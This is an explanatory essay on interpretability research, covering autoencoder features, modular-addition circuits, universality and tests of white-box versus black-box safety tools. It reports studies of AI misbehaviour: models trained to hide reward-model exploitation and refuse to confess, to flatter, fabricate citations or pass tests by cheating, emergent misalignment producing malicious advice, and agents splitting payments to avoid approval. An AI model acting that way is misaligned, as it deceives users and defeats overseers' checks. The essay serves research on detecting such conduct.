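In a different experiment, the researchers failed to map one algorithm onto a small network that compared pairs of objects. The algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping, and they suspect that their mappings were too small. So researchers may be unable to find a mapping even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

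### Features that depend on a random start

Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone proposing an algorithm first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether this avoids the difficulty. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

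For the small model Pythia-160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Two larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

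Larger autoencoders overlapped less, although longer training increased the overlap. This suggests that autoencoders don't differ only because each finds a different part of one long list of real features. If that were the only reason, their results would be incomplete but wouldn't conflict, and larger autoencoders should overlap more because each would have room for more of the list. Autoencoders with a penalty on total feature strength, like the version described earlier, agreed more than the newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

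Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. If more than half of the features have no counterpart when someone trains the autoencoder again, failing to find a feature for lying is weak evidence that the model has no concept of lying. This is a problem for some researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features and checking them to show that it will never lie.

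### How researchers could choose

The obvious way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the mappings. Most interpretability researchers already do this by looking for directions in the activations. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss part of what the network does if they use only linear mappings, but can find whatever they like if they allow any mapping. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read their results as support for linear storage, but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

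Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will work when the candidates are almost equally simple, because there is little reason to reject an explanation for needing just one more neuron than its rival. Simplicity seems more useful for judging the mapping. In the Pythia experiments, a simple mapping was enough for the trained model, while the untrained model needed a complicated one. If researchers reported a mapping's complexity along with its accuracy, readers could see how much of the algorithm the mapping might have supplied.

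I would be a mistake to rely on accuracy alone, since the most convincing check is whether an explanation works on new cases.

The flexible mappings for Pythia worked on new sentences about familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from the mappings' training data. A mapping that had captured how the network tracks givers and receivers should have worked on new names too. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Gao and colleagues' account of nested brackets did well by this standard, because it predicted mistakes on long lists before anyone had observed them.

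Two other works from 2026 try to make the choice of description more rigorous. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Someone who swaps activations, for example, usually assumes that the chosen parts include every route by which the information reaches the output, and that the swap does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can find a causal abstraction without a prior hypothesis in systems whose connections have a simple, low-rank structure. So far it has been tested in simulations and on a network that does arithmetic. The result suggests that only some kinds of system may have one correct higher-level description, and nobody knows whether large language models are among them.

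Researchers could also accept several descriptions. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Geiger and colleagues give a small example from computing. A circuit receives two pairs of digits and reports whether the digits match in both pairs or in neither. In one description, the circuit checks each pair and compares the results. In another, it checks the first pair and, separately, works out the final answer in one go. The values in the second description determine those in the first, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. The descriptions contain the same information and differ only in which changes count as a single step.

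Having several descriptions like these is harmless. The danger arises when two descriptions fit every test so far but predict different behavior in an untested situation. For example, "the model refuses because the request is harmful" and "the model refuses because it suspects a test" could both fit a thousand refusals, but they would predict opposite behavior once the model was confident that nobody was testing it. For safety, researchers don't need a single correct description as long as all the descriptions that fit their tests give the same predictions in the cases that matter.

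### Abstractions that different minds would share

John Wentworth and David Lorell are more optimistic that some descriptions are special. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they study when two minds with different internal concepts can be sure that they can translate between those concepts. Their answer depends on a kind of hidden variable that they call a natural latent.

Take two parts of the world that we can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for them if it meets two conditions:

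1. It explains everything the two parts have in common, so that once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
2. We can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of the gas in Marr's bottle comes close. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the motions of the molecules in two distant regions of the bottle, after the gas has settled down. We can calculate the temperature very accurately from either region. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the detailed motions in one region from those in the other.

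Now suppose that a second person predicts the same observations with a different variable, $\Lambda'$, which meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. The theorem guarantees that $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda'$. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. By the second condition,

$$\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

for some functions $f$ and $g$. Fix a value of $\Lambda'$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can be always equal only if neither of them varies. So each value of $\Lambda'$ allows just one value of $\Lambda$. Whatever concepts the second person uses, they determine the temperature.

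Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the conditions are necessary for this guarantee, and their results still hold roughly when the conditions are only roughly met. Many ordinary concepts will not meet them. If two friends give the same verdict on a film 80% of the time, we can't learn anything from one verdict alone that we could also learn with certainty from the other, so no natural latent explains their agreement. One observer might attribute the agreement to similar taste and another to persuasion, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one observer's concept will translate into the other's.

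The theorem assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the same observations and divide the world into the same parts. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation might be. A mind that memorised $X_1$ would meet the first condition, since someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ from being told $X_1$ again. The temperature is a function of that memory, but nobody would say the mind had the concept of temperature. The flexible mappings in the untrained language models relied on the same lack of a limit on complexity.

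*Natural Latents* tries to close this gap with an intuition instead of a theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common, so a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. A system that must cope with unreliable inputs should too, because the latent appears in every part. Both expectations are plausible for brains and trained networks, and experiments could test them.

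If they are correct, interpretability researchers would have reason to expect familiar concepts inside a network, and to trust features that appear in every autoencoder more than those that appear in only one. Benson-Tilsen would also have support for the claim that people can reach the right concepts without decoding the machine, as his speaker Red expects them to do with J-trees. Singular learning theory would gain less, because the theorem concerns what a mind knows about the world, not the steps it takes to reach an answer. The 38,019 automata that Snikkers and colleagues sorted gave identical answers on every test and differed only in those steps.

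For alignment, the important question is whether a goal could be a natural latent of a system's behaviour. It could if every large enough sample of behaviour revealed the goal, and if the goal explained what the samples had in common. A person's devotion to their children might roughly qualify. A deceptive model's goal would not qualify if the model behaved well except in the rare situation where it expected to succeed, because nobody could work out the goal from the ordinary samples. Researchers might still find such a goal in the activations, but this theorem does not guarantee that their concepts would match the model's.

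## Whether mechanisms stay the same across models, damage and training

Even a correct description of one network may be of little use for understanding the next. AI companies replace their models often, and the ones that worry safety researchers most do not exist yet. Today's findings about mechanisms will help with those models only if they have similar mechanisms. In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis is that networks that learn related tasks develop similar mechanisms, whatever their architecture or starting weights.

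### The case against relying on structure

In 2025, Matt Farr and colleagues challenged this expectation in a position paper, MoSSAIC. They think mechanistic interpretability, and probably much other safety research, rests on two assumptions. One is that as AI systems become more capable, their structure will change slowly enough for present methods to stay relevant. The other is that researchers can draw reliable conclusions about safety from that structure.

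Multiple realizability is a problem for both. If a network can produce the same behaviour by several internal routes, blocking one route does not remove the behaviour, and a later model may use a route nobody has studied. Experiments have also shown that a model under pressure can keep its behaviour while its activations change.

Farr and colleagues use "substrate" to mean the environment that lets a calculation run anywhere other than on a whiteboard. Less formally, it is the layer that people don't have to think about. It covers Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels, so for a language model it includes the architecture, the number format of the weights and the chips. These details can matter even when the calculation stays the same on paper. For example, quicksort and mergesort are two standard ways to sort a list. Their number of steps typically grows at the same rate as the list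 gets longer, but they run at different speeds because they use the computer's memory differently.

In a stranger case from 1996, Adrian Thompson used an automated evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart, on a chip whose connections can be rearranged by software. Some parts of the winning circuit were essential even though nothing connected them to the path from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic effects on nearby parts, so an engineer with a perfect wiring diagram would have removed them. The case is also a problem for critics of low-level research, because a description in terms of logic gates left out what made the circuit work.

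Farr and colleagues expect AI systems to become harder to characterize in stages. Developers first put new tools around an unchanged model, then people invent new architectures, then AI systems invent them, and finally a system modifies itself. The early stages have begun. Mamba, for example, is an architecture that processes text without the explicit attention patterns of a transformer. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that its calculation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they had to adapt the transformer tools before using them. Earlier work therefore remained useful after some adaptation, though a more radical change could require much more.

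### Networks that make up for a missing part

The MoSSAIC argument relies on experiments in which researchers damage a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. They compared how much a layer directly adds to the right answer's score with how far the score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. Later layers typically made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

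Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which encourages it to develop backups. This model was not trained that way, so its ability to compensate seems to have arisen without that encouragement. Such compensation is a problem for circuit research because someone who relied on ablation alone would conclude that an important layer hardly mattered.

But compensation does not always mean that a second mechanism has taken over. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from Pythia-160M and traced about 30% of the repair to layer normalisation, a fixed step that rescales the activations to a standard size. For a simplified example that leaves out the centring it also does, suppose the activations are (8, 6), where the first number supports the right answer. Their length is 10, so after rescaling the support is 0.8. Removing a head that supplied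 3.5 of the 8 leaves (4.5, 6), which has a length of 7.5, so the support falls to 0.6. If the length had stayed at 10, the support would have fallen to 0.45. In this example, rescaling repairs 43% of the damage without any other part of the model changing what it does.

Rushing and Nanda treat their 30% figure as a rough guide because they measured it on the small share of tokens where the heads had the largest direct effects. Still, this part of the repair is simple arithmetic, so researchers who know about it can allow for it. Real backups are harder to allow for, but researchers can look for them by removing several parts together, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. Self-repair is therefore mainly a problem for explanations that name one part at a time, since a larger unit that includes the backup could be quite stable.

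### Two ways to add on a clock face

Comparing networks trained separately on the same task tests universality more directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks' task used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Earlier researchers had found a network that places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. On the 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, since

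$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

and attention is the part of a transformer that can multiply.

When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers alike, they found what they call the Pizza algorithm. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which line through the centre it lies on. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the lines divide the disc into slices. Doubling the angle of the midpoint gives the answer:

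| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Doubled | Answer | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 390° = 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | none | – | not determined | 0 |

The last row shows the method's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their midpoint at the centre, where every line meets, so the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network reduces this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

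The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer $c$. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers on a circle,

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues increased attention from fixed to normal in other networks, the networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

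Some networks also found solutions other than Pizza and Clock. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. If tiny networks solve the same addition problem in such different ways, a language model might contain many unrelated methods for the same job, and researchers would learn little about one model by studying another.

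Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input and established that the neurons double the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that question by describing the neurons as carrying out numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces.

### A shared method one level up

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

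The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. On the 12-hour dial, 9 + 10 is 7. Suppose we know only the answer's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. A remainder of 1 when divided by 3 allows 1, 4, 7 and 10. A remainder of 3 when divided by 4 allows 3, 7 and 11. Only 7 is in both lists. This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. The networks seem to do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons gives high scores to the answers near the right one on its own circle, and only the right answer scores highly in every group.

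If we ignore the Pizza factor, we can score each answer by adding up the cosines from each circle. With $k = 3$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.95, so they are hard to tell apart. With $k = 3$, 17 and 44, the circles Zhong and colleagues found in their Pizza network, the right answer scores 3 and the next number up scores only 0.69. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and the numbers they counted in trained networks grew the same way.

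They tested the idea on networks of both kinds with one to four layers, and on simpler networks without attention. Nearly every first-layer neuron followed a simple wave. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves generally kept the networks accurate, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave.

The shared method does not specify how a network computes each group's preference. McCracken and colleagues compare the method to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Networks could therefore differ at one level of abstraction but match at the next level up, and a researcher who called them only "the same" or "different" would miss this.

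The way the researchers found the method is also relevant to Benson-Tilsen's doubts, because measurements of neurons forced them to change an idea from mathematics into a new one. They began with an old theorem and expected networks to use it when the size of the dial had suitable factors. The networks did use circles based on such factors more often, but they also used other circles, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. The researchers therefore replaced the theorem's exact groups of numbers with approximate ones.

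Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that networks of these kinds learn the Clock at all. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron receives one wave for each number. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two angles and both waves have the same offset $\phi$, the neuron's input is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

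The offset differs from neuron to neuron, but the two sums in brackets are the same for every neuron in a group. They are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. A group of any size therefore encodes only one point in a disc, which is the representation in the Pizza algorithm. If the two offsets vary independently, the group instead encodes the position of each number separately, and the possible pairs of positions form the surface of a doughnut.

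Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined whole groups of neurons at once. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the Pizza. Only a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added or averaged, used the doughnut.

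This removes the best-known counterexample to universality, but the main evidence concerns the input to the first layer of neurons, and the networks' output scores did differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. Their Pizza network measured 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85, so something after the disc must treat that distance differently. Mostly the same people wrote both 2025 studies, so an independent check would be valuable.

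Small changes in design can still have large effects. A one-layer network without attention that receives each number as a bare label learns all 29 possible circles for a dial of 59. With a second layer, or a learned representation of the numbers, it uses far fewer. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Their claim that similar methods appear in other tasks of this mathematical type is still a conjecture.

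The episode also makes it harder to trust published explanations. The task has a short exact definition, the networks are tiny, and several teams had complete access to them, yet nobody noticed for two years that the Clock network contained a disc. When two explanations disagree, the networks may differ, or one team may have misread its network.

### What recurs in language models

No one has compared complete algorithms across language models in this way, but some of the studies described earlier cover more than one model, and broad patterns seem to recur. The main difference between characters was the same in all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, and concept swaps in the workspace worked in both a larger and a smaller version of Claude. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that some directions stay usable through almost all of a model's development.

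Finer details recur much less. Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn mostly different features. Some of that mismatch comes from the autoencoders rather than the model, so it doesn't show that two models have little in common. But Zeng and colleagues' steering procedure worked for far more traits in one model than in another, and that difference is harder to attribute to the procedure alone.

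These results fit the pattern from modular addition, where the outline of a method was more stable than its details. They partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want researchers to work where the most stays constant. But the stable outlines may not be detailed enough for safety. Every chat model may have a direction for its usual character, while the circumstances in which a particular model departs from that character could depend on details that change with each release.

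The other two programmes depend on stability in different ways. A learning coefficient can be defined for any network with a loss, so the idea would still apply to a new architecture, but the practical results may not carry over. The data weights that Wang and colleagues calculated for one reward model helped its close relatives much more than they helped a model with a different architecture. Byrnes's programme depends on a brain-like way of learning from rewards, not on any circuit recurring.

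### A theory that adapts to each system

Farr and colleagues propose "live theory", an approach between the study of mechanisms and purely abstract theory. They think purely abstract theory ignores too many details to predict what a real system will do, so they don't want it to replace the study of mechanisms. They illustrate their approach with conference invitations. An organiser used to write one template and let software fill in the names, but can now describe the purpose of the message and have a language model write a different one for each guest.

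In the same way, researchers would write an informal account of a concept such as deception, and AI systems would turn it into a precise definition for whatever system someone wanted to study. The definition might refer to directions in a transformer's activations, or to the messages that agents in a group send. The proposal assumes AI that is good at mathematics but still needs people to decide what is relevant.

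The group has also begun to define "substrate" formally. The definition has four parts: the language for instructing the system, the rule that turns those instructions into behaviour, the available resources, and the part of that behaviour an observer can see. The fourth part is useful for safety testing because it separates what a model does from what a given test can reveal.

The group measures the similarity of two substrates by how much of their behaviour they share, and its main example is the Clock and the Pizza. Their similarity is 0 if behaviour means the scores for all possible answers, and 1 if it means only the final answer. The group accepts that somebody has to choose what counts as the same behaviour, but that choice is most of the problem of levels, and its definition includes no guidance on how to make it. The example is also less clear now that the two networks seem to share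 a representation.

The remedy is at an early stage. Groundless' *Research*, a list of the group's own work, includes the position paper accepted by the ILIAD conference, a workshop report, many hours of recorded talks, and eight prototype interfaces that about 20 people built at a training programme in 2025. It lists no experiment in which live theory correctly predicted something about an AI system.

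If an AI system in such an experiment defined deception for a new architecture, somebody would have to check that the definition picks out deception rather than some other behavior. They could test it on known cases of deception, if they had any, or examine how models with that architecture work, which would mean studying mechanisms again.

### When the system is more than one network

The discussion so far has been about whether a single network stays the same, but many current systems are larger than one network. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, keep notes in files, call other programs and exchange messages with copies of itself.

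A long chain of reasoning makes circuit analysis much more laborious. An attribution graph explains one token, so a chain of 5,000 tokens would need 5,000 graphs and an account of how they fit together. But the chain is in words, and researchers can test it with the same kind of swap they use on activations. If a model works out a dose of medicine and writes that the patient weighs 80 kilograms, a researcher could change this to 40, let the model continue and see whether the dose halves. If it does, the written sentence is part of the mechanism. If the dose stays the same, the model is getting the weight, or the dose, from somewhere else. Researchers need this test because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's was when it described carrying the 1.

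Farr and colleagues worry that goals could move out of the network in systems like these. For example, an agent might keep a plan in a file and read one line at a time. A linear probe trained to detect planning might then find nothing, because the model only ever carries out the current line. This is a reasonable concern about existing probes, but the plan can influence the model only through its activations. An overseer who inspected both the file and the activations would have a fair chance of finding it.

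Groups of agents are harder to oversee because a harmful plan may not be present in any one member. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above £5,000, and four agents each send £2,500 to the same account. Each payment is within the rules, and each agent may have an innocent reason for it. If one agent divided up the money, an overseer could look for the plan in that agent. If the division arose from the way the agents share out work, no agent has a deceptive thought to find, but the company has still paid out £10,000 without approval. Jones and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with two real models in 2024. A person could use the pair to get harmful results without breaking the stronger model's safeguards, because that model received only requests that looked harmless.

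Andrew Critch describes an even broader possibility, in which competition between companies leads to the same bad outcome whichever AI systems they use and whichever jobs they automate first. If he is right, replacing every model with one that has different circuits would change little. A useful description would refer to incentives, contracts and the flow of messages. These terms come from economics and the study of organisations, and are also quite far from the mental vocabulary Benson-Tilsen wants. Researchers could still test such a description by intervention, for example by blocking one channel between agents or changing how the agents are paid. They would also need to know something about the individual agents, because a new rule helps only if the agents respond to it as expected.

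## Which level of description best predicts and changes behaviour

The most direct way to compare levels of description is to test methods that work at different levels on the same task. Since 2025, several groups have done this with safety-relevant tasks, such as recognising that a user wants help with something harmful or finding a fault that a model conceals. The methods include black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which also use its weights or activations.

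### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of two ways to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. One was a linear probe trained on labelled prompts, and the other was a classifier built from one or a few features of a sparse autoencoder. Their team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders partly because of the results.

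They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this. They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

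The probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt is rated higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best single feature could not properly separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Part of the reason is that autoencoders lose information. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

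The features did help reveal a flaw in the datasets. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final test. This probably helped the probe too, since it might otherwise have learned them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also compared feature classifiers with ordinary probes, using 113 datasets with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They simulated a researcher who uses whichever method scores best on a validation set. Adding feature classifiers to the options can hurt this researcher's results. For example, a feature classifier might score 0.91 in validation against a probe's 0.90, but then score 0.87 on new data where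 the probe would have scored 0.89. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher picked features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Features also did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was a fair summary of the English examples but wrongly predicted that the feature would respond to the French ones.

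The study also shows how easily a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. When every method read only the last token, feature classifiers beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. When the feature classifiers could use the whole prompt, their share rose to 19.6%. The researchers then gave ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, and the feature classifiers' share fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results disappeared in the same way throughout the project once the team had built a strong baseline.

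Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that we can learn much about autoencoders from such tests. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better classifier, because there was little reason to expect a classifier to generalise better just because it used few concepts. Another participant in the discussion gave the analogy of a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from the general's own. The general should use the home concept to judge whether an act was honourable by home standards, but needs the troops' concept to predict what they will do. The participant therefore suggested using features to predict whether a model will refuse a request.

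This objection is fair, because both studies tested how well researchers could detect properties of a text, not how well they could predict a model's behaviour. But it helps the case for autoencoders only if their features match the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

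### One character behind many kinds of misbehaviour

Features were more useful for a problem where nobody knew which concept to look for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result at OpenAI after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained only on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. It is true that the model learned to give wrong advice about cars, but that description of its training does not predict its answer about money.

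To find a better description, they compared the model's activations before and after the harmful training:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions, ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and selected the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making the model incoherent.
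4. They subtracted the same features from the misaligned models and checked that the misbehaviour decreased.
5. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm or joke advice. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including nasty ones. A nasty character is likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character lowers the loss in the new training, and the model also picks up the rest of the character's behaviour.

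Here researchers used a low-level tool to find a high-level explanation. Making a persona vector requires naming the trait first, but this team found the character by reading through a ranking. They report that autoencoders let them progress faster than simpler kinds of representation engineering did. They identified the character without a circuit, but expect that explaining how the features interact may require one.

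The feature for the toxic character also gave an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

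Repairing the models was easier and did not require features. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A reader might even have discovered the character without examining the models' internals, because some reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" before they answered.

Wang and colleagues' case was unusually easy because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and had questions that triggered it. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic character and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. An auditor could read 100 descriptions but would also have to work out which mattered, and the team did not test whether this was possible.

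Later work suggests that the result extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature could make up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for likely origins of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

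Anyone who examines a misbehaving model can find something unusual in it and call that the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Safety researchers also want to find faults that a model has learned to conceal. In an "auditing game" published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

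The result seems to favour white-box methods, but it can't be credited to autoencoder features alone, because the winning teams also tried to trick the model and searched the training data. A small part of that data was obviously suspicious, and Marks later said that searching it by meaning had been a good baseline. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the same criticism, adding that such a search might not work on a real hidden goal, because the training data would probably not reveal it.

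Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess, half by a milder method and half by a stricter one.

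The agent could always talk to the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it had ten guesses at the habit.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the habit |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
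| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and then received the milder training, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best black-box tool raised it to 86.6%. On models given the stricter training, the agent was slightly less successful with the white-box tools than with conversation alone.

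The evidence from individual habits is more mixed. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever it discussed a specific law. The agent found this habit in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 when it also had autoencoder features for AI governance and criticism of governments. Other tools did better, including a white-box tool that describes activations in words (14 runs) and two black-box tools (15 runs each).

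Another model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 with another.

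The agent often had the right evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that did nothing but pass the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Benson-Tilsen expects this kind of failure, in which the investigator has the data but lacks the idea that would make sense of them. The agent also failed this way with black-box evidence. It read summaries of conversations in which a model became more and more enthusiastic, and it mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues were therefore testing the agent, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, as much as the tools. A more capable agent might get more out of both kinds of evidence.

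Steering towards honesty did harm for a different reason. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

Questioning a model works well when its answers reveal what it is doing, so the method's benchmark results depend on how much the answers reveal. *Pando* (2026) varies this by using models whose explanations of their decisions are faithful, absent or misleading. With faithful explanations, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. Most white-box methods did poorly when explanations were absent or misleading, and access to the model's internals helped only when the tool isolated the features that the decision depended on.

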